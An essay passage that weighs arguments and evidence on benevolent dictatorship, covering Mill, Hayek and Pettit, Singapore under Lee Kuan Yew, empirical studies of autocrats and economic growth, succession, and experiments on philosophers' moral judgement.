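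Mill's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He compares free states with despotic ones of the same period, such as the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, or Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria and pre-revolutionary France, and credits the prosperity of the free ones to their freedom. But he chose the pairs himself, wealth may have helped to bring about freedom, and he admits that only part of each free community enjoyed that freedom. Economists now have better data on growth under autocrats. To show that passive people become envious, he ranks whole nations by envy, with "Orientals" first and southern Europeans next, which is prejudice rather than evidence. His claim that a good despotism does more harm than a bad one in a fairly advanced country is also hard to accept, because people who have grown passive may recover their energy, while a bad despot's killings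 are irreversible.

Human development includes what people are like, so someone planning its course cannot treat their passivity as a side effect. A committee that made every decision correctly might still leave people less capable by deciding for them.

### Could he raise active citizens?

Mill imagines a good despot trying to prevent this by allowing a free press, leaving local business to local people and even consulting elected councils, while keeping taxation and the final say over law for himself. Mill agrees that this would remove many of the evils of despotism. But people would learn about public affairs and form their own opinions, and sooner or later a majority would oppose something the ruler wanted. If he gave way, he would cease to be a despot and become a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or live in permanent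 conflict with his people, which Mill thought could only end with the ruler yielding or losing his place. Education leads to the same difficulty, since people who learn to think come to want control of their own lives. Mill's example is the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century, who had been educated by the Jesuits.

Mill's reply holds for a ruler who wants both active citizens and the last word on everything. It is less convincing for a ruler who gives way on most questions and insists on a few. People who oppose him on one question may support him on the next, so a lasting majority may never form against him, and a popular ruler can often persuade people. Imperial Germany had a lively press, mass parties and an elected parliament, but only the emperor could dismiss the chancellor. That arrangement lasted from 1871 until Germany's military defeat in 1918. It was far from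 an absolute monarchy, but it suggests that mixed systems can last longer than Mill expected.

A mixed system, however, would not help a defender of guardianship much. A far-sighted ruler would probably reserve for himself the few questions about what people should be like and how many there should be. His citizens would still have no practical reason to think about those questions, so he would lose the benefit of their judgement where he needed it most.

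### Mill's exceptions

Mill did accept temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, provided that the dictator, like the Greek lawgivers Solon and Pittacus, used all his power to remove whatever kept the nation from being free. This exception is consistent with the rest of his argument, but a ruler who leaves after a few years cannot steer a development that takes two centuries.

His exception for colonies is harder to defend. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill calls despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided the aim is their improvement and the means actually achieve it. He compares such societies to children who still need care from others. Mill himself joined the East India Company, which ruled much of India, at seventeen in 1823, and drafted its despatches from London until the British government took over its powers in 1858. In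 chapter 18 of the *Considerations*, he argues that a good native despot is a rare accident, but that a more civilised nation ought to be able to supply its dependencies with good despotism constantly.

Nearly everything Mill had argued against the good despot applies to the East India Company. Its directors were further from the people they governed than any member of Parliament was from a London labourer, and Mill never visited India. He concedes in the same chapter that foreign rulers cannot tell from their own feelings how a measure will affect their subjects. The Company also paid its shareholders' dividends out of Indian revenue, so it had an interest in deciding that Indians were not yet ready to govern themselves. The Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* (2023) opens with his remark that part of preparing a people for good institutions is to "kindle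 a desire for them", which is hard for a government that trains people to obey.

Someone could drop the exception and keep the rest of Mill's argument, which would be more consistent without it. A defender of guardianship might instead extend the exception to everyone, arguing that on questions such as human heredity, all of humanity is still in its childhood and needs a guardian. But Mill's version requires the guardian to be a nation that has already been through the stage its subjects have reached. Nobody has lived through the next two centuries, so nobody has the experience to be that guardian on these questions.

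Mill also wanted to give educated people extra votes, an idea still found in proposals to weight votes by knowledge. In chapter 8 of the *Considerations*, he uses occupation as a rough sign of intelligence, so employers, merchants and members of the professions might have two or more votes each. But he says the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else together, and that anyone, however poor, should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. He would deny the vote to people who cannot read, write and do simple arithmetic, as well as those who pay no taxes or live on parish relief.

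Giving some people more votes damages Mill's case less than his exception for colonies does, because most people would still take part and could still remove a government. But it commits him to the view that some people judge politics better than others and that a public rule can identify them. The rule he chose shows the danger of such tests, because it gives more votes to employers, and he had accused Parliament of mistaking the employers' view of strikes for the whole truth.

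### Knowledge that nobody has collected

When Mill governed India by letter, he faced a difficulty that the economist Friedrich Hayek later made central to the case against planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepts that a well-chosen body of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but argues that decisions also depend on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or who could do a job better than the one they have. Millions of people each know a little of this. They cannot simply report it to the centre as statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

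Hayek's example is tin. Suppose that a mine closes, or that someone finds a new use for the metal. The price goes up. A manufacturer who uses tin need not know why, but he now has a reason to use less of it or switch to a substitute. Demand for the substitute then rises, and so does its price, so its buyers economise in turn. Soon tens of thousands of people are saving tin, although only a handful know what happened and nobody ordered them to. To get the same result by command, a planning board would have to know how easily each of them could manage with less.

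Some of the relevant knowledge is also unspoken. Hayek argues in *The Constitution of Liberty* (published in part by the Foundation for Economic Education as *The Case for Freedom*, 1960) that people rely constantly on habits and skills they could not fully explain, from ways of arranging a house to know-how in production. A reformer may wrongly judge such a habit meaningless and abolish it. Other knowledge, including knowledge of what is worth wanting, does not exist yet. Hayek says that we do not know what another generation will find good or beautiful. He adds that a freedom only one person in a million will use may matter more to everyone else than the freedoms they all use, because of what that person might discover.

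Mill had made a similar argument about ways of life. He wrote in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* that since people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, there should be "different experiments of living", so that anyone who sees fit can test a way of life. If some people have the treatment that lets them live to 150 and others refuse it, both groups can eventually see how the long-lived spend their extra years. That comparison is impossible if a committee makes the same choice for everyone.

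Mill restricts such experiments to conduct that does not injure others, but some choices about human development affect people who never agreed to take part, such as children whose parents have altered their heredity. Nobody can try out a smaller world population privately. It is also not always clear who should judge the results. Hayek expects groups with the "wrong" beliefs to decline, but a society may prosper by conquest or slavery, so its survival is poor evidence that its values are good.

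One reply to Hayek is that a ruler does not have to plan everything. He can leave tin to the market, survey people about what they want and let each province try a different policy before he chooses one. The reply succeeds completely for tin. Hayek's argument counts against central planning of the economy, which a dictator can give up while keeping power.

These tools work less well for the larger questions. People may not tell a dictator's surveyors the truth, and a survey covers only the options someone has already thought of. A ruler can learn a great deal from provincial experiments, but he chooses what to try and what counts as success, and his officials have reason to report that the experiments worked. Markets offer no help in some cases, since the people of 2200 cannot bid today for the world they would like. Elected governments have some of the same difficulties, but they do not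 have to forbid other people from trying what officials think mistaken. Hayek objects mainly to any single body having the power to forbid this. A ruler who gave up that power would learn more, but he would no longer be choosing the course.

### The kindly master

All these arguments concern results, so a ruler with good enough results could answer them. The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the ruler's position itself. In an interview with Persuasion, he cites the Roman image of a slave with a kindly, gentle master. The master may let him do whatever he likes, but he does it by permission and is still a slave. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares the slave's position to having every door open while a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. Domination means being subject to such a power, even if its holder never uses it. Mill came close to this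 view when he wrote that people whose despot allowed them great liberty would still be "legally slaves", though of an indulgent master.

Mill's argument that despotism makes people passive fails if the despot's subjects turn out lively and public-spirited, but the complaint of domination could still apply. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that people can be dominated without knowing it and without any change in how they feel or behave. His test is whether they can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. He contrasts his view with that of Niko Kolodny, who thinks being set beneath another person in a hierarchy is the more serious wrong. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a stronger party can presumably end this subordination by refusing to use or endorse his power, but this would not end domination,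 because he could always change his mind.

Some critics think the kindly master troubles us only because he might turn cruel. If so, a master certain to stay kind would do no wrong by keeping slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives Pettit's answer, that the aim should be to make him less of a master, not merely a better person. Other critics point out that a large enough group of fellow citizens could also interfere with anyone it chose, so nobody is ever wholly free of domination. Pettit asks only for enough security to pass his test, and a group, unlike a dictator, has to agree before it can act.

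A more practical reply is that people may reasonably give up some independence for a better life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats non-domination as one good among several and gives the example of a community with no arbitrary power, where known and settled rules regulate life down to the smallest detail. Few people would want to live there. Beaumont's *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* similarly defends Mill's view that coercion can reduce freedom of choice even when nobody is dominating anyone. If a dictator could give everyone twenty more healthy years, it would not be foolish to accept his rule. Anyone who says that no gain in health or safety could justify accepting such rule has to explain why people depend on employers and doctors for much smaller gains.

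But employees can resign and patients can find another doctor, even if it is sometimes hard, whereas nobody can remove a benign dictator. People who accepted his rule would be making a trade they could not reverse if he stopped keeping his side of it. They would also be making it for others. A person may give up her own independence for twenty more years of life, but that does not entitle her to give up her neighbour's or her grandchildren's. Every generation imposes a great deal on the next without asking, and a democratic majority does so as much as a king, but in a democracy the grandchildren also inherit the power to change what they dislike.

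## Modern autocrats credited with development

Singapore is the usual candidate for a country whose people did well by giving up political independence for a better life. Lee Kuan Yew, its prime minister from 1959 to 1990, is a harder case for critics than Mill's imaginary despot because his results are on record.

### Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew

When Singapore left Malaysia in 1965, it was a port without a hinterland, many of its people were unemployed, and the average income was about 500 US dollars a year. By 1990 it was about 12,000 dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Partly on the advice of a Dutch economist, Albert Winsemius, Lee Kuan Yew's government courted foreign manufacturers when many new states were shutting them out. It paid officials well, prosecuted corrupt ones, and built the flats in which more than four in five residents lived by the end of his term. It also required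 workers and employers to pay into a savings fund, and by 1984 their combined contributions equalled half of a worker's wage.

Few elected governments would dare to ask for that much. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that growth requires investment, which leaves people less to spend now and so causes discontent (recounted in Rizio and Skali, 2020, *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*). A ruler who does not fear the voters can wait for the results. This is the best argument for Lee's way of governing, and it applies even more strongly to policies that take generations to bring benefits.

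It is less clear how much of the growth Lee caused. Hong Kong, another Chinese-speaking port with British law, was slightly richer than Singapore in 1990, although its colonial governors had done much less to direct industry. This suggests that a well-placed port could become rich in those decades under quite different rulers. It is not evidence for democracy, since Hong Kong's governors were not elected.

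Lee also governed under some checks, so he was not a full dictator. Singapore held regular elections, and his party, the People's Action Party, could have replaced him. Foreign companies could take their factories elsewhere. Until 1994, litigants could appeal some cases to the Privy Council, a court in London. Some of these checks were weak. The opposition held no seats in parliament from 1968 until it won a by-election in 1981, newspapers needed a licence every year, and the government held one former opposition member of parliament, Chia Thye Poh, for 23 years without trial. In 1988 the Privy Council restored another opposition politician's right to practise law, and within a year parliament restricted appeals to the council.

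Lee's government also tried to lower the birth rate. In 1965 women in Singapore were having more than four children on average. The government set up a family planning board in 1966 and began its "Stop at Two" campaign in 1972. It charged mothers more for each additional delivery, withdrew paid maternity leave after the second child, and gave children from larger families lower priority for school places. By 1975 the birth rate had fallen to the level that would eventually keep the population steady, and it kept falling.

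In 1983 Lee complained that educated women were having too few children, a worry because he thought intelligence was mostly inherited. The next year his government gave graduate mothers' children priority in primary school admission if the mother had at least three children. It also offered poor, less educated mothers 10,000 Singapore dollars to be sterilised after one or two. Many people were angry, including graduate women, and his party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in the election that December. The government dropped the school scheme in 1985, and in 1987 it replaced its "Stop at Two" campaign with one encouraging parents to have three or more children if they could afford them.

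The school scheme lasted about a year because voters could punish the party for it, which citizens under a benign dictator could not do. The "Stop at Two" campaign lasted fifteen years, continuing for twelve after the birth rate had reached its target. By 2023 women in Singapore were having fewer than one child each on average, despite decades of payments to parents. The campaign may not have caused much of this, since births fell at least as far in Hong Kong without such penalties. But the government later regretted discouraging births, and it did not find a way to raise the birth rate again.

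### Why a selfish ruler might want a rich country

Lee may have sincerely wanted the best for Singaporeans, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a ruler does not need good intentions to promote development. In his account, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls one territory and expects to stay, so he does better by taking a regular share as tax and leaving people a reason to produce more. He will also pay for roads and police, since a richer country yields more tax.

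Suppose a ruler takes 40% of national income and is considering a road that costs $100 million. He gets 40 cents of each extra dollar the country earns, so he gains from building the road only if it adds more than $250 million to national income. The country as a whole would gain if the road added just over $100 million. The secure ruler therefore leaves some good roads unbuilt, but he builds many more than a bandit who expects to be gone next year.

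Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, reads Olson as saying that a secure autocrat has a wider interest in future growth than a democratic government has. But Olson argued the reverse in his 1993 article, because members of a ruling majority earn part of the national income as well as taxing it. If they levied the same 40% tax and earned 30% of the remaining income, they would gain 58 cents from each extra dollar and would build the road if it added about 172 million.

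Olson's theory depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for 32 years, long enough to seem like a stationary bandit. According to Rizio and Skali, average income more than halved in that time, while he amassed a fortune of about five billion dollars. The political economist Stephen Haber, whose work Easterly summarises, also points to long-ruling autocrats who kept seizing property. A defender of Olson could reply that Mobutu never felt safe, even though he lasted. That may be true, but it would mean that nobody can tell whether a ruler is a stationary or a roving bandit until his reign is over.

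Even if Olson is right, the ruler he describes has an interest only in what he can tax. He has reason to want his subjects healthy, skilled and numerous, but also obedient. He has no particular reason to care whether their lives are good in ways that do not raise revenue.

### Nine miracles in ten

Commentators often describe Lee, Deng Xiaoping in China and Park Chung-hee in South Korea as benevolent autocrats. All three presided over very fast growth, but this does not show that fast growth needs such a ruler. Suppose that 90 of 100 poor countries are autocracies and 10 are democracies, and that nine of the autocracies and one of the democracies become growth miracles. Nine of the ten miracles would then be autocracies, even though one in ten countries of each type succeeded.

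| | Countries | Miracles | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Democracies | 10 | 1 | 10% |

In the example, autocracies produced nine in ten miracles only because most of the countries were autocracies. A country choosing between the two systems would have had the same chance of a miracle with either. The nine-in-ten figure is the probability that a miracle country is an autocracy, but the choice depends on the probability that an autocracy will become a miracle.

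The real figures are close to these. Easterly found that between 1960 and 2008, income per person grew by more than 4% a year in nine of 89 autocracies and one of 13 democracies in the developing world. It shrank by more than half a per cent a year in ten developing countries, all of them autocracies, so an autocracy was about as likely to decline at that rate as to grow by more than 4% a year.

Thirteen democracies are too few to support firm conclusions, since one more miracle would have doubled their success rate. Even if democracies had the same 11% risk of disaster as autocracies, there would be about a 21% chance that none of the thirteen would have one. The counts don't support the impression that autocracy is the proven way to grow, but they don't show that democracy is safer either.

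Research and news coverage have reinforced that impression by focusing on successes. A commission sponsored by the World Bank studied thirteen countries that had grown fast for at least 25 years and concluded in 2008 that such growth "requires strong political leadership". It did not study countries that had strong leaders and stayed poor. Easterly found that the New York Times printed about 42,000 articles on the average successful autocracy between 1960 and 2008, compared with about 5,700 on the average failed one. China accounts for some of this gap, but a comparison that gives less weight to extreme cases still shows about four times as many articles on the successes.

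### When a ruler dies in office

A better test would change the ruler and keep everything else the same. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken came close in 2005 by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths do not usually depend on the economy, so if growth shifts more than usual afterwards, the leader probably mattered. Elections are harder to interpret because voters often remove a government when the economy is doing badly, so a later change in growth may have nothing to do with the new leader.

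Jones and Olken found that growth shifted when autocrats were replaced, but not when democratic leaders were. They estimated that replacing a leader with one who is better by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* gives Mozambique as an example. Its economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land, and grew by 2.4% a year under his successor after Machel died in a plane crash in 1986. But a civil war that began under Machel ended in 1992, so the change of leader was not the only difference between the two periods.

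This is good evidence that rulers affect growth, but not that autocrats do good, because the test counts a fall in growth after a ruler's death in the same way as a rise. In Mozambique, for example, growth rose after Machel died.

The effect also seems to fade. Easterly re-examined the same deaths and found that about 65% of a country's unusual growth in the first five years had disappeared in the next five. An effect that fades so quickly could not explain Singapore's growth under Lee, which was three or four percentage points above the world average for decades. Even the difference between autocrats and democrats is uncertain. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, cite a study that repeated the analysis with a later edition of the same income data and found that democratic leaders affected growth but autocrats did not.

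### How much credit one leader deserves

A country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. The survey *National Leadership and Economic Growth* reports an average correlation of 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction. A leader who governs for six years may therefore have a good record because of rising copper prices or good harvests.

To see how misleading this can be, Easterly simulated growth figures in which leaders made no difference, then calculated each leader's apparent effect in the usual way. The simulated autocrats' apparent effects still had a standard deviation of about 4.0 percentage points, compared with 5.7 in the real data, which went back to 1858. Real autocrats did differ by more than luck would explain, but luck alone could explain most of the apparent difference between good and bad ones.

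Easterly and Pennings borrowed a method from research on schoolteachers. A teacher whose class does well in one year may have had able pupils, so researchers move the estimate of her skill towards the average, and move it further when the scores are noisy. Using this method, Easterly and Pennings attribute only an eighth to a quarter of any extra growth to a national leader. If a country grows four percentage points faster than expected, they attribute between half a point and one point to its leader. That share includes whatever the finance minister and the central bank achieved, which favours the leader.

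Lee's own case is harder to judge because he governed for so much of the period that there is little to compare him with. Singapore also grew strongly, though more slowly, under his successor, Goh Chok Tong. Lee may have been a great leader and Goh a good one, or Singapore might have grown fast under most competent people.

A later version, *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020), estimated the effects of about 650 leaders who held office for at least three years. Only about 45 of these effects were distinguishable from zero, and autocrats were no more common among them than democratic leaders. Judging a leader by average growth in office was less accurate than assuming that every leader had no effect. The leader with the largest positive effect was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana. The 2017 paper classed him as an autocrat, although he faced opposition parties in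 regular elections.

Leaders may still matter, since a method that cannot detect most effects will miss real ones. But these results suggest that the identification condition is hard to meet. Growth is one of the few results of government that economists measure every year in nearly every country, and even with decades of hindsight they cannot tell who most of the good rulers were. Citizens who want to choose a wise ruler in advance, for purposes much harder to measure than growth, have far less evidence.

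### Are good autocrats more common than luck would predict?

Rizio and Skali studied 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counted those under whom economic growth was clearly above the average for all countries and years. If autocrats made no difference, about 2.5% of them, or roughly 17, would meet this standard by chance. The actual figure was 3.3%, or about 22, a difference that chance could explain. Growth was clearly below average under 6.8% of the autocrats, or about 45, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

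The pattern held when they left out short reigns, allowed nine years for a ruler's policies to take effect, or measured employment instead of growth. It also held for public spending on health and education. They then compared growth before and after each successful autocrat took power and found no clear change, which suggests that these rulers mostly inherited growth already under way. Growth fell, however, when unsuccessful autocrats took power.

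Average growth under autocrats was about 0.8 percentage points lower than under other leaders, which may reflect conditions that autocracies share, such as poverty or war. If these conditions lower growth in all autocracies, more autocrats will fall into the bottom group and fewer will reach the top, even if they are no worse than other leaders. Comparing growth before and after a ruler took power partly addresses this problem, but rulers often seize power in a crisis, which may itself lower growth. Rizio and Skali also count as autocrats many leaders of mixed systems that hold some kind of elections. Their evidence is strong against the claim that autocrats regularly produce unusually high growth, but it gives weaker support to the claim that bad autocrats cause most of the damage.

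### Rule by one man and rule by a party

Until about twenty years ago, most studies found no dependable difference in average growth between democracies and autocracies. The best-known evidence of a difference is in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), where Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson concluded that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. They compared each country before and after the change, and adjusted for income in the previous four years because autocracies often collapse during a slump. As a further check, they used the fact that countries tend to become democratic when their neighbours do. It is hard to be sure of that check because it assumes that neighbours' revolutions do not affect a country's economy in other ways, such as through trade.

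But "autocracy" covers very different ways of governing. Saddam Hussein decided almost everything in Iraq. Mexico's ruling party governed for seven decades, but each of its presidents had to leave office after six years. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separated these two kinds of autocracy, using data from up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. They call a regime personalist when one ruler or a small group around him holds power, and institutionalised when a party, a legislature or an organised military command limits what the ruler can do.

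In the raw figures, income per person grew by 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37% in personalist ones. Growing one percentage point faster would make a country about 64% richer after fifty years. The researchers then applied the 2019 study's method, with separate estimates for the two kinds of autocracy. Institutionalised autocracies never did clearly worse than democracies. Whenever autocracies as a whole did worse, the loss was concentrated in the personalist regimes. Their national income was about 1% lower in the first year after a change from democracy.

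They suggest several reasons. Investors have less protection when no party or legislature can stop the ruler from taking their property. A ruler with a small circle of supporters can buy their loyalty with favours and spend less on schools and clinics. People who fear him tell him what he wants to hear, and he may prefer loyal subordinates to able ones. The data fit parts of this account. On one measure of personal rule, these regimes had less private investment and more riots. On another, they had fewer children in school, higher child mortality and more civil war.

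The result is less firm than the averages suggest. The researchers tried seven combinations of measures and found a statistically significant penalty in only three. The measures often differ on who counts as a personalist ruler, and even Mao Zedong is classified as one by some but not by others. The finding for institutionalised autocracies also does not prove that they do as well as democracies. In one of the main comparisons, the plausible range for the first-year difference runs from a loss of about 0.6% to a gain of about 0.7%, which only just includes the 0.6% loss that the same data show for all autocracies together. The paper, revised in January 2026, is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and its data stop before Xi Jinping came to power in China and removed many of the limits on his own rule.

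Blattman and colleagues give Lee's party as an example of an institutionalised autocracy, in contrast to Mobutu and Saddam. Singapore is therefore evidence about institutionalised autocracy rather than about rule by a benign dictator, whom nobody can overrule or remove. Whatever his intentions, such a dictator holds the same kind of power as Mobutu and Saddam. A theoretical model by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, which Rizio and Skali describe, also suggests that autocracies work better when the ruler's power is limited. In the model, an autocracy performs well when the group that put the ruler in power can dismiss him for doing badly without losing power itself.

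This evidence supports giving a leader colleagues who can say no, but it does not show that they need to be experts. A ruling party shares power among several people who can check each other, as an expert committee might, but it promotes people for loyalty and for winning internal fights as well as for knowledge.

### What growth leaves out

All these studies measure rulers' performance mainly by income. This is reasonable, because income pays for food, medicine and schools, and economists have records of it going back more than a century. But rulers can influence the official figures. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about a third. Blattman and colleagues checked whether personalist regimes under-report their income, which could have made personalist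 rule look worse for the economy than it is, and found no consistent evidence that they do.

Even accurate economic figures would leave out most of what a wise course involves. Singapore's national income does not reflect Chia Thye Poh's 23 years in detention, or the passivity that Mill thought people fall into when someone else does their thinking. Easterly and Pennings remark that many of history's "Great Men" are almost as famous for tyranny as for what they did for the economy.

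Growth figures can even make a mistaken policy look successful. When people have fewer children, a country at first has more workers for each dependant, so income per head tends to rise for a few decades. Later those workers retire, and fewer people replace them. In 1984, an economist judging Singapore's "Stop at Two" policy by growth would have called it a success, but the government abandoned it three years later.

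Growth is still some guide to a government's judgment on other matters, since a government that starves its people is unlikely to make wise decisions for their descendants. If a ruler fails at something as visible as growth, there is little reason to trust him with harder questions, but success is much weaker evidence that he would answer them well.

### Succession

One ruler may bring a country thirty good years, but a plan for human development that spans two centuries has to rely on successors. In Rizio and Skali's data, autocrats stayed in office for about nine years on average, so two centuries would require about 22 of them. If each handover had a 90% chance of producing a ruler as wise as the last, the chance that all 21 would go well would be 0.9²¹, or about 11%. If every ruler lasted thirty years, as Lee did, there would be only six handovers, and the chance would be about 53%.

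That is a harsh way to count, because a country can recover from one bad ruler. China grew quickly within a few years of Mao's death. It may be fairer to measure how much of its time a country spends under bad rulers. If one dictator in ten is bad and every dictator rules for thirty years, the country spends 10% of its time under bad ones. A democracy that chooses badly twice as often, so that one leader in five is bad, does nearly as well if its voters remove bad leaders after five years and keep good ones for ten. It spends about 11% of its time under bad leaders, and each of them has five years in which to do irreversible harm rather than thirty.

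Dictators have particular difficulty arranging a good succession. An able heir with his own supporters has a reason to take over early, so a ruler who values his own safety may prefer a weak heir or none. Olson saw one advantage in hereditary monarchy, since a king who expects his son to inherit has a reason to care what happens after his own death. But as Aristotle pointed out, the son may be no better at ruling than anyone else.

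Singapore's first handover went well. Lee had preferred another minister, Tony Tan, but the younger ministers chose Goh, and Lee accepted their choice and stayed in the cabinet until 2011. Lee's son became prime minister in 2004 and handed over to Lawrence Wong in 2024. Singapore has had more peaceful handovers than most autocracies achieve, under a party that could choose its next leader against the founder's wishes.

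Party rule can fail more slowly. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Acemoglu in which an oligarchy may at first grow faster than a democracy, because its rulers are also the most productive people in the economy and pay low taxes. They use their power to keep competitors out. This does little harm while they are the best at what they do, but eventually the best opportunities are in industries they know nothing about, and the country falls behind. A ruling party could protect its founders' ideas about families or heredity in the same way, and it could not tell from falling profits that those ideas were out of date.

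## Tests of whether experts judge better

A ruling party that wanted to know whether its ideas about families were out of date could consult people who study families. These advisers would have to predict a policy's effects and judge whether those effects were good. Researchers have tested the two abilities separately. Prediction is much easier to test, because predictions can eventually be compared with what happened.

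### Singer's case for moral experts

For much of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that people could learn from philosophy how to act. A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. C. D. Broad thought that ethical theory helps people act rightly about as much as the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps them play golf. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) recalls both views, which he had challenged as a young lecturer at Oxford.

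In *Moral Experts* (1972), Singer starts from cases where duties conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, it would be honest to tell him and charitable to give the money to famine relief, and wanting to do right does not settle which is better. Answering such a question is hard because a person has to gather facts, decide which of them matter, combine them with a basic moral view and allow for his own bias, such as a liking for meat when he is wondering whether it is right to eat it. Singer concludes that people who know moral concepts and arguments well, and have time to think, will reach a soundly based conclusion more often than people who lack both.

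That is plausible, but a soundly based conclusion may still be wrong. Moral reasoning starts from a basic moral view, so two people who start from different views may reason faultlessly to opposite conclusions. Singer's best-known argument has this limit. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they do not condemn people who fail to save a distant child's life at a similar cost. Singer thinks these beliefs are inconsistent. Hardly anyone would decide that it is not wrong to let the child in the pond drown, but Singer admits that this would also restore consistency.

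The philosopher Sarah McGrath accepts that moral questions have right answers and that some people may be better than others at finding them, but she doubts that anyone can tell who those people are. In the podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, she told Pierson and Gibert that you can check a weather forecast by going outside and a cobbler's work by wearing the shoes. But you have to use your own moral judgement to check whether Singer or a follower of Kant is right about ethics, and that judgement is what you were hoping the expert would improve on. This is close to Estlund's objection to rule by experts. McGrath also thinks that a list of qualifications Singer later proposed, including sound logic, knowledge of the main theories and time to reflect, is too easy to meet. An attentive undergraduate would qualify, and professors who far exceed the requirements still disagree.

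McGrath thinks people have some evidence about who judges better. If you have often disagreed with a friend and later come to share her view, you have some reason to trust her next time. This is a kind of track record, but a friend who was merely persuasive could have one too.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, thinks McGrath's argument has consequences few people could accept. If nobody can tell whose moral judgement is better, everyone should give equal weight to everyone else's, and an opponent of slavery would have to take account of all the people in past centuries who approved of it. McGrath has conceded that abolitionists had good reason to discount opponents whose money came from the slave trade. People can therefore recognise some bad judges even if they cannot recognise an expert. Whoever appointed the longevity committee could leave out anyone who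 owned shares in the treatment or had the medical facts wrong, but many honest, well-informed candidates would still disagree.

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, separates strong moral experts, who are reliably right, from weak ones, who are good at working out what a moral view implies. Singer's argument makes a good case for weak experts. They could usefully advise a committee or anyone else, but a committee that claims to know the wise course needs strong experts. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but philosophers have a stake in that conclusion, and they disagreed about what the expertise consists of.

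### Testing moral judgement without an answer key

A test can show that a moral judge is unreliable even if no one knows the right answers. The order in which someone reads two cases does not affect what is right in either, so it should not affect a reliable judge's answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used this test on professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some of their cases came from the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in ethics. In Switch, you can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing a man in front of the boxcar.

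In a 2012 blog post, Schwitzgebel describes the usual pattern. People who read Push first tend to condemn pushing the man, and then to judge flipping the switch about as bad. People who read Switch first tend to accept flipping the switch but still condemn pushing. The order of the cases shifted the philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's.

Three years later, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same researchers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they read that case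 first and 4.2 when they read it second. The researchers did not detect a smaller order effect among philosophers, and time for reflection did not reduce the effect.

Ethics specialists were no less influenced by the order of the cases than other philosophers. Among professors of ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them.

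A further task in the 2015 study involved a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. (A similar case involved a nuclear accident, and the results combine the two.)

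| Share choosing the gamble | Wording: how many will die | Wording: how many will be saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other graduates | 83% | 43% |

Suppose one of the two programmes is the right choice. If it is the gamble, philosophers chose correctly 79% of the time with one wording and 32% with the other, an average of 55.5%. If it is the certain option, they chose correctly 44.5% of the time on average. Either way, they did about as well as chance.

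There may be no right choice in this case, however, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average. A philosopher who thinks them equally good can choose either without making a mistake, and the wording may have decided which one they chose. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested another defence, that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts who know the puzzle should realise the numbers are exact. They add that, if Mandel were right, the wording should have had the same effect on the second case people read as on the first, but answers to the second case moved towards those people had given to the first, which had the opposite wording.

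In 2012, the order of the cases also seemed to change which general principles philosophers accepted, but this finding did not hold up in 2015. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% did after the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, no clear difference. This matters for a committee because its members would probably argue more from principles than from their reactions to single cases.

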